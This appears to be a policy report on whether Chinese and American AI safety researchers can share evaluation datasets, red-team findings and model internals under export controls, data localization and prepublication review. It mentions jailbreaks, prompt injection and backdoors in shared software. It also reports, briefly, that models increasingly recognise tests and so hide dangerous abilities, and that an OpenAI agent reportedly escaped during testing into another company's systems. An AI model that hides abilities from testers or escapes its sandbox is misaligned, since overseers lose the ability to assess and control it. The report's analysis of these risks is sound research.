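# Whether cross-border AI safety research can work under data localization and prepublication review rules

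## What safety researchers share and the rules that limit it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and how to prevent it. Technical researchers measure what a model can do, try to make it misbehave, examine its internal workings to find out why, and build safeguards. Much of this work depends on material that others hold. For example, a laboratory testing whether a foreign model will help with a cyberattack needs access to the model, a set of test tasks and, preferably, notes from earlier tests.

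Governments in China, the United States and Europe limit what data and technology may leave their territory. Governments, funders and employers sometimes check research findings before publication. Experts and officials disagree about whether researchers in rival countries can still do useful safety work together under these limits, and whether they should.

Safety researchers disagree less about the dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable answers, loss of human control over a system) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the experts who advised on the report. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

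### Why a finding in one country matters in another

People in different countries often use the same models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A flaw in such a model is present in every copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A week after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, whose developers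 do not release the weights, completed it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, which matters as much to organisations in other countries as to those in China.

Attack methods also carry over, even between unrelated models. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), Chinese and Western experts warn that jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read) and flaws in the software around AI agents can all spread quickly across systems, and that no single company or region sees the whole path. The same experts assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with such problems. Only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for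 sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. The assessment used public information, so it would miss a confidential channel between two governments.

Safeguards also fail too often for any country to treat the problem as solved within its borders. Bengio (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Testing has also become harder. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. One laboratory's method for detecting this would be very useful to other laboratories.

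American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and stayed there in later years, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Co-authorship is a rough measure of exchange, because two people can write a paper together without sending any datasets or model files across a border, and the rules mostly concern those datasets and files.

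### Evaluation datasets, red-team findings and model internals

An evaluation dataset is a set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. One example is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing on the target, which is the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and that a score from one benchmark of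 41 tasks has a wide margin of error.

A second laboratory that has the dataset can repeat the measurement or run it on a model that the first could not access. But if the questions get into a model's training data, its scores rise without any gain in ability, a problem that Bucknall and colleagues mention among the weaknesses of current testing. So the more widely a team shares its questions, the sooner they are likely to stop measuring ability. Some datasets are also sensitive because they contain the words of real people.

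A red-team finding is a record of how testers playing the attacker, known as a "red team", got a model to do something harmful or forbidden. Before the American company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The most important finding came after the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that, as it understood, the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration that the company reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. This account is the company's, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The government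 restricted the model because of that concern, and for a time nobody could use it.

Such a record can be a one-line description or a full transcript. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades what a company might give outside evaluators as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. It puts red-teaming transcripts in the comprehensive grade, along with complete internal evaluation reports, but warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. The lines that let a colleague reproduce the failure, and so check and fix it, are the ones an attacker would want, so better paperwork does not remove this difficulty.

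Model internals are a model's weights, the checkpoints saved during its training, and the activity inside it as it runs. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion individual weights, or parameters, and Moonshot scheduled their full public release for no later than 27 July 2026. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, record what happens inside it and alter it. A developer can publish the finished weights but withhold the checkpoints, which are useful to safety researchers because they may show when in training an unwanted behavior appeared. An ordinary outside user of a closed model such as Fable 5 can exchange text with it but can't see these internals.

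### Four kinds of rule, and one that is easy to confuse with them

Data localization is a legal duty to keep certain data inside a country. The Atlantic Council's study of Chinese health data policy, *Balancing openness and control*, includes an early case, China's 2014 measures restricting the overseas storage of population health information.

A data export rule is less strict. It lets certain data leave a country, but only after a filing, a contract or an approval. Chinese law, for example, requires a security assessment before the export of "important data", which is data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest.

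A technology export control is a law that forbids sending listed technology or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 by letter on 12 June 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable or its sister model Mythos, including transfers to its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government relaxed the controls after about two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had then restored global access to Fable 5.

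One file can fall under more than one of these rules. For example, a recording of a model's internal activity while it reads a patient's question may fall under technology controls because it could reveal how the model works, and under health data rules because it derives from someone's health data. The Atlantic Council notes that usage logs and model outputs from health AI systems often raise the same concern about health data.

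Prepublication review is a check by a government, funder or employer before researchers may publish or share their findings. For example, an AI company may read its staff's papers before they go to a conference, or a ministry may ask to see a manuscript before it is published. This review matters within a country as well as across borders, because colleagues at home cannot use a withheld finding either.

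Pre-release model review, in which a government tests an AI model before the public gets it, is distinct from prepublication review of research findings. In the United States, it began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and said it was unclear whether the system stops developers from sharing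 models with foreign governments.

China's rough counterpart is a set of rules requiring security assessments and algorithm filings for public AI services that can sway opinion or mobilise people, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases. The rules don't cover research or internal uses.

Pre-release model review should have little effect on a university group that never releases a model, though the group may still have to submit its paper for prepublication review. Model review can also limit the sharing of safety findings, because the American order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. What official testers learn about a model before its release may reach researchers elsewhere late or not at all.

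### A laboratory in Beijing and a laboratory in Boston

In a hypothetical case, university laboratories in Beijing and Boston want to jointly test a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed model, using the same questions and attacks, and compare the results.

The laboratories want realistic test prompts in both languages, so each draws prompts from the chats of 12,000 users in its own country. Some of those chats are about health. Prompts from real users may be harder for a model to recognise as a test. Bucknall and colleagues also think international cooperation is especially useful for testing models across languages, because the work needs people who know each language and culture. The laboratories would also share a list of jailbreaks that is unpublished because the jailbreaks still work. They would exchange checkpoints and recordings of internal activity to see whether the two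 models fail for similar reasons.

| Material | From Beijing | From Boston | Rules most likely to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation dataset | Prompts from the chats of 12,000 users in China, some about health | Prompts from the chats of 12,000 users in the United States, some about health | Data localization; data export rules |
| Red-team findings | Its entries in the list of working jailbreaks | Its entries in the same list | Prepublication review; technology export controls |
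| Model internals | Checkpoints and internal activity of the Chinese model | Checkpoints and internal activity of the American model, if the developer agrees | Technology export controls; data export rules where the activity derives from users' chats |

The two teams are in unequal positions, even though the columns look balanced. Once the Chinese model's weights are public, the Boston team can download them and record the model's activity without asking anyone in Beijing. It needs its partner, or the Chinese developer, only for the checkpoints. The Beijing team can obtain nothing from inside the American model unless the company that owns it agrees, and perhaps the US government too, so the Boston team would be promising something it does not own. Under a letter like the one Anthropic received, even giving a Chinese doctoral student in Boston access to the American model would need a licence.

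Instead of swapping files, each partner could send its question or code to the place where the other holds the data or model, and take away only the results. This approach, called remote analysis, changes which rules apply but does not necessarily avoid them.

### When an exchange counts as reciprocal

Plenty of scientific agreements open with a promise of mutual benefit, so the promise is poor evidence. The word "reciprocal" here describes an arrangement that passes a three-part test:

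1. Both sides kept contributing.
2. The promised return was delivered.
3. Exchange survived at least one serious dispute.

The arrangement fails the first part of the test if Beijing sends its prompts but Boston's lawyers hold back the American ones. It fails the second if Boston sends its prompts and jailbreaks but not the checkpoints it promised, even if relations stay friendly. Suppose a newspaper then reports that one of the shared jailbreaks has turned up in a real attack, each side suspects the other, and a ministry orders a halt. The exchange passes the third part if material is moving again some months later, on the old terms or new ones. An arrangement that has never had a serious quarrel is untested and does not yet count as reciprocal. The test is deliberately narrow, and an exchange could pass it and still be unwise, for instance because both sides supplied each other with things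 that neither should have had.

AI safety has only a short record to judge by this standard. Genetics and biodiversity offer a much longer one for comparison, because states in those fields claimed control over research material and bargained over its use. China's 2019 regulation on human genetic resources ties their protection and use to national security, the Atlantic Council notes. Elsewhere, bargaining led to benefit-sharing, which requires those who use another country's genetic material or data to give something back, such as money, products, access or training. Jailbreaks differ from seeds and virus samples in ways that may undermine the comparison, but governments that held genetic material had to decide whether to share it and what to ask for in return, much as Chinese and US authorities must with AI safety research.

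## The case for cooperating within the rules

Several supporters of cooperation would leave the rules as they are. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings at which American and Chinese specialists compare how they test models and reduce the dangers they find. The meetings would not involve bargaining or cover export controls or Chinese access to American models. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants stricter controls, as agreeing that even tougher controls would not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

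Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI. In September, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

Official talks do not give a laboratory in Boston permission to send anything to Beijing. Researchers can stay within the existing rules by choosing subjects that need little sensitive material. They can also publish their work openly, because export controls mostly exempt information that is already public.

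### Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while each had weapons aimed at the other. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of avoiding an accident, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control.

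The United States shared the designs unilaterally. It didn't need reciprocity to benefit, since Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet warhead without authority. The precedent is less helpful for jailbreaks, because an engineer could describe the lock without describing the bomb, but no part of a working jailbreak is similarly harmless to share.

### Choosing subjects that give little away

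Universities typically ask researchers to check a foreign partner's identity and military links, and to consult sanctions and export-control lists. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks cover what a particular technology might reveal. They describe four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety.

Cross-border safety research may make AI more capable overall. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, improves both safety and performance. The research may also help a rival country more than one's own, which mainly worries the country in the lead. It may expose secrets unrelated to AI, because researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to them. Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding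 a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then consider these dangers in four areas of research.

| Area | What partners would work on | What keeps the risk down | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about a model, a dataset or a data centre | Partners can limit the checks to claims that both already know about | Inspectors may learn about a site's security; a partner may build in a way to cheat |
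| Protocols | Written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Partners write down what both already know and handle no models | Countries and companies may bend a standard to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, or a shared computing cluster | General testing software reveals little about either country's systems | A partner may tamper with the system or use it to build stronger models |
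| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safely they behave | Measuring a model does not in itself improve it | Testing techniques may improve a rival's models; some tests involve secrets |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas and infrastructure and evaluations the harder ones. Evaluations are hard partly because testers must draw out a model's best performance to learn how much harm it could do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, raised scores on many tasks, and some reasoning models now come with the instruction built in. A rival who learns such a technique from a safety test can use it in a product. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Joint testing may also require partners to open their models and testing systems to each other, which is hard even for competitors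 in one country. Anthropic and OpenAI only came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models in 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The ranking is a judgement, and Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid evaluations. They think jointly writing benchmarks carries limited risk and that partners can test for false or biased content without involving national secrets. By that reasoning, the laboratories in Beijing and Boston could safely write a bilingual test for false medical claims, as long as they made up the prompts instead of taking them from users' chats.

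### What researchers from the two countries already do

Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety. They left 2023 and 2024 out of their co-authorship figures because the data were incomplete, so the figures predate the American controls on AI models. They also count a paper once for each foreign country on it, so a paper from Boston, Beijing and London adds to both the Chinese and the British totals.

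*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that joint research grew while official cooperation collapsed, because it needs no diplomatic agreement and private foundations can pay for it. The longest-running example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two institutions have met twelve times since October 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and a crisis over Taiwan. They have produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026.

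This nearly passes the three-part test for a reciprocal arrangement. Both sides kept contributing, the joint glossary exists, and the meetings continued despite serious disputes. But the glossary contains nothing that either government would want to keep within its borders. Li also concedes that such research seldom influences policy, and that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the American standards agency's work.

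### Where American and Chinese documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already hold similar views. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

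The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and systems that tell users too little about how they reach a result. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and adversarial testing (red-teaming). Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap, and the countries also differed on what companies should have to disclose. The weak overlap on privacy is a problem for the laboratories in Beijing and Boston, whose test prompts come from private chats.

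A grade of "moderate" can hide a large difference. A Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. Two laboratories could therefore both report testing for chemical dangers while measuring different things.

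Siddiqui and colleagues therefore propose discussing different topics in different forums. Governments would discuss tests for AI abilities that matter to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Standards bodies would cover the reliability and adversarial testing of commercial products. Scholars and retired officials could compare newer ideas, such as registers of models, in unofficial talks. The choice of delegates also matters. MacCarthy and Schonander report that at an official meeting in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

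The documents are now old. The American ones included Biden's order, a major source for the study, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Official concern in China has also shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The two countries may be closer on dangerous capabilities than the 2024 documents suggest.

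### Verification as a joint project

Verification confirms or refutes a specific claim, such as that a named model was trained on a named dataset, whereas an investigation would have to find out what data the developer used. The question can be narrow enough for a rival to answer it without learning much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

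Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad aims for AI governance into concrete claims that another country could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Dong, of Tsinghua University, similarly urges scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how outsiders can check a system without seeing its weights or trade secrets, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

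The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share authors. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum co-wrote all three of the main papers. The forum also convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Bucknall and colleagues cite one of those meetings as a reason to consider verification.

Designing a check is also much easier than using one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, treats the subject as a technical problem but acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may arise before technical ones. Researchers in Boston and Beijing might lawfully design a method together and then find that no data centre would let them try it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on such checks could also serve as a guide to evading them.

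### Whether the easy subjects matter enough

Bucknall and colleagues ranked subjects by risk and left the benefits for others to study, so a low-risk subject on their list could also be of little value. For example, an agreed definition of a jailbreak would not tell the Boston laboratory which jailbreaks work. Some advocates of cooperation care most about the higher-risk subjects. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says that sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, would be among the most valuable results of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander make testing and red-teaming a key part of their proposed exchange. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, wants joint work on research and data for detecting risks, evaluating models and responding to incidents.

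One reply is that verification will matter a lot if governments ever want to limit AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can verify it. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Both countries would find a verification method easier to trust if they had helped design it. But this benefit depends on a future agreement. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim for a treaty.

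Sheehan proposes sharing some of the harder material selectively. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Where a direct technical exchange seems too risky, the participants can discuss their general approach to testing instead. Selective sharing makes sense for a safeguard whose effects on safety and capability researchers can measure separately. It is harder to apply to techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, because the same instruction makes the test more accurate and the model more capable.

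The nuclear locks are a better answer to the charge that shareable subjects are trivial. They guarded against one of the worst accidents imaginable, and the United States could still explain them to its main enemy. AI safety researchers would need to find something comparably important and as easy to separate from what it protects. Standards for securing model weights are a candidate. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on technical frameworks for securing weights while each keeps its own security measures secret.

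### Publishing for everyone

The Boston laboratory may be exporting technology if it emails a testing method to Beijing, but export controls will mostly not apply if it posts the same method on a public website. Researchers could therefore publish methods, datasets and even weights instead of sending them privately. In many cases they wouldn't need a licence or a partner they trust.

Different people defend different parts of this argument. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls on AI companies to resume publishing technical information about their models. Leading companies in the US and China probably understand the industry-wide figures already, so publication should hardly change the balance between them. Publishing weights also has supporters in both countries. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the Chinese company Zhipu has described wider access to language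 models as a defence against harm. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open and that the US government encourages open models as well. They think the two countries should work together on making such models secure, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Openness can also make joint work safer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and offering large rewards for finding flaws, so outsiders have a chance to spot a backdoor one partner has hidden.

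Published work already crosses the border without any agreement. *MAD problem* reports that Baidu and other large Chinese laboratories have adopted open-source code by Anthropic developers that governs how AI agents communicate. Yet Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, the model that most worried the company, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount.

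Publishing does not avoid every rule. Chats in which Chinese users discuss their health remain personal data, and posting them online would make them available in every country. A funder or ministry that reviews papers beforehand can block publication. Researchers who publish also lose any leverage to ask for something in return, because rivals can download their work without publishing any of their own.

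### Findings too dangerous to publish

The findings that other laboratories most need may also be unsafe to post online. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, but the organisation that reports it bears the burden and may expose the weakness to attackers. Publishing model weights presents a similar problem, because the original safeguards are difficult to keep in place once anyone can alter the model.

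Researchers can publish the method and overall results but withhold the prompts that worked. Readers then learn that a kind of attack succeeds, and how often, but cannot easily check the claim. A company can also delay publishing a jailbreak until it has repaired a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, and the jailbreak may still work on other companies' models.

In the most dangerous cases, governments could warn each other privately. The notification system that the United States and China proposed in September might carry these warnings, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that common incident-reporting standards should specify what information goes to whom. A warning would reach officials first, and if the Boston laboratory later heard of it, researchers there would still need the prompts to test a repair.

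## The case for restricting exchange, and the case for making it conditional

Even a private warning between governments reveals something about how advanced the sender's research is. Some people would therefore share fewer AI safety findings with a rival, while others would share them only if the rival gives something in return. Both groups fear that one country will gain more than it gives.

### The American case for holding back

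Many methods for making AI safer can also help a rival compete. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality. A developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

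Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is another example. Researchers hope it will provide evidence that a system is safe to use, but according to RAND, its findings have also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. These systems were no safer, but they needed fewer resources, which matters to Chinese developers because export controls limit their access to advanced chips. RAND doesn't name the designs, so it is hard to judge how much interpretability contributed to them. If the concern is right, though, it applies to the laboratories in Boston and Beijing, which want to compare checkpoints and internal activity.

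A safety method could also increase risk by making people bolder. RAND compares such methods to "seatbelts and brakes", which let a driver go faster. American officials shared nuclear locks with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. Similarly, an army might adopt an AI system that had become somewhat safer but was still unreliable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds, in a formal model, that a moderately hostile country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leading country. An exchange that helped it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology sooner.

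RAND concedes that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. But delay would also mean that people in many countries who use Chinese open-weight models wait longer for safer ones. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. If a few months really would decide the race, then, both countries would be under the most pressure to neglect safety, and shared safety methods would be most useful.

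A warning may do harm even if it leaves out the technical details. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a danger in its own system and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival sees the warning, infers that the laboratory may be ahead, and decides whether to speed up. In one worked example, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings. If the laboratory can also warn defenders confidentially, the figure falls to 8 per cent, and the warnings reduce the probability of an accident by 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.02.

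Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real behavior. In the model, warnings reduce the overall risk even though some provoke the rival, provided that a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. But the confidential channel works because the rival doesn't know about the message, so a warning from Washington to Beijing would not have the same protection.

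The other American worry is that China will take from an exchange without giving back. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks China sees America's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China may also have less safety testing to share. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI figures showing that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety evaluation results with any model release over the past year.

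But help has also come from China without any agreement. When an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the episode as a reason to cooperate. One incident can't show that exchange between the two countries is balanced, but American policymakers considering restrictions would have to weigh what the United States might lose.

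RAND itself suggests that the United States and China stay in contact but avoid technical cooperation, and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting, where China has experience to offer. It also notes that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made it easier to share nuclear locks.

### The Chinese case for holding back

Chinese critics suspect that the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while trying to stop China from catching up. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, points out that Washington wants to discuss shared risks but keeps adding sanctions and export controls. After the release of Kimi K3, for example, the US Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks.

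Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, who reports the warning, thinks officials fear that "AI safety" will become a justification for restrictions, as "national security" did for blacklists and export controls. In a July speech, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

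An essay in September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to confirm this suspicion. Amodei called for AI companies to slow down for safety reasons. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he also urged the US government to block sales of advanced chips and chip-making machinery to Chinese buyers, and to restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad. The state-backed newspaper Global Times responded that the true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" (*China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) accused Amodei of protecting Anthropic's business. Amodei had also written that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

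The critics can point to more than one essay. Before Trump returned to office, the United States organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that talks give the United States a view of China's successes and failures, and that refusing to talk would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remark gives a Chinese official a good reason to stop the Beijing laboratory from sending its jailbreaks, since a list of jailbreaks that work on a Chinese model is a list of that model's vulnerabilities.

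A related complaint is that other countries want China's best technology but withhold their own from China. In October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control lists. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that certain countries restrict China's ability to do research while forcing it, directly or indirectly, to hand over technology. He said updating the lists would help prevent them from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

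The suspicion of containment is reasonable, because some American supporters of talks say openly that they want containment too. McGuire would combine a safety dialogue with export controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". But a self-interested warning can still be true. If an American laboratory finds a jailbreak that works on Kimi K3, Moonshot would want to know about it, whatever the laboratory's motives.

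Distrust of the United States also leads some Chinese researchers to favor openness. Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it to everyone. China's official position also favors cooperation between the two countries. After Xi's visit to the United States in September, Ambassador Xie Feng urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called for joint "guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

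### Sharing as a repeated exchange

Conditional exchange accepts that each government will control what leaves its territory. It relies on each side to keep sharing because it wants to keep receiving what the other shares, and that incentive is only sometimes enough.

Suppose the laboratories in Boston and Beijing send each other a batch of red-team findings every month. A laboratory gains 5 points from each batch it receives and loses 2 points for each one it sends, to account for staff time, legal work and any help the batch gives a competitor. If both send, each gains 3 points a month. A laboratory that receives a batch and sends nothing gains 5 points that month, but its partner then stops sending for good.

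In a single month, a laboratory gets more points by taking than by sharing. Over a longer period, the better choice depends on how likely the exchange is to continue. If there is an 80 per cent chance after each month that both governments will allow another, the exchange will last five months on average. A laboratory that keeps sharing can then expect 15 points, while one that takes once and stops gets 5.

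Let *b* be the value of receiving a batch, *c* the loss from sending one and *p* the chance of another month. Sharing is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *p*) in total, and taking one batch while sending nothing is worth *b*. Sharing is therefore at least as good whenever *p* is at least *c*/*b*, which here is 40 per cent.

| Situation | Value of a batch received | Cost of sending a batch | Lowest chance of another month at which sharing pays |
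|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Review delays each batch until half its value is gone | 2.5 | 2 | 80% |
| A laboratory can take for five months before its partner notices | 5 | 2 | 83% |
| Boston gets less, and its findings strengthen a competitor | 3 | 4 | Sharing never pays |
| As above, but Beijing adds a return worth 3 points to Boston | 6 | 4 | 67% |

Delay reduces the value of each batch. If that value fell below 2 points, neither laboratory would have a reason to continue, however stable the politics. Boston may also have no reason to send a batch if Beijing's comes much later. Suppose Boston sends one today and Beijing promises one in five months. If the exchange has an 80 per cent chance of continuing each month, it has only a 33 per cent chance of lasting that long. The promised 5 points are then worth 1.6 on average, which is less than the 2 points Boston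 loses by sending.

Secrecy increases the gain from cheating. If Boston needs five months to notice that Beijing's batches contain nothing useful, Beijing can expect 16.8 points from cheating, compared with 15 from honest sharing. Secrecy can also make an honest partner look like a cheat. Boston can't tell whether the Beijing laboratory chose not to send a finding or a ministry held it back, and might end a good exchange by mistake. It would help if reviewers let the laboratory at least say that it was withholding something.

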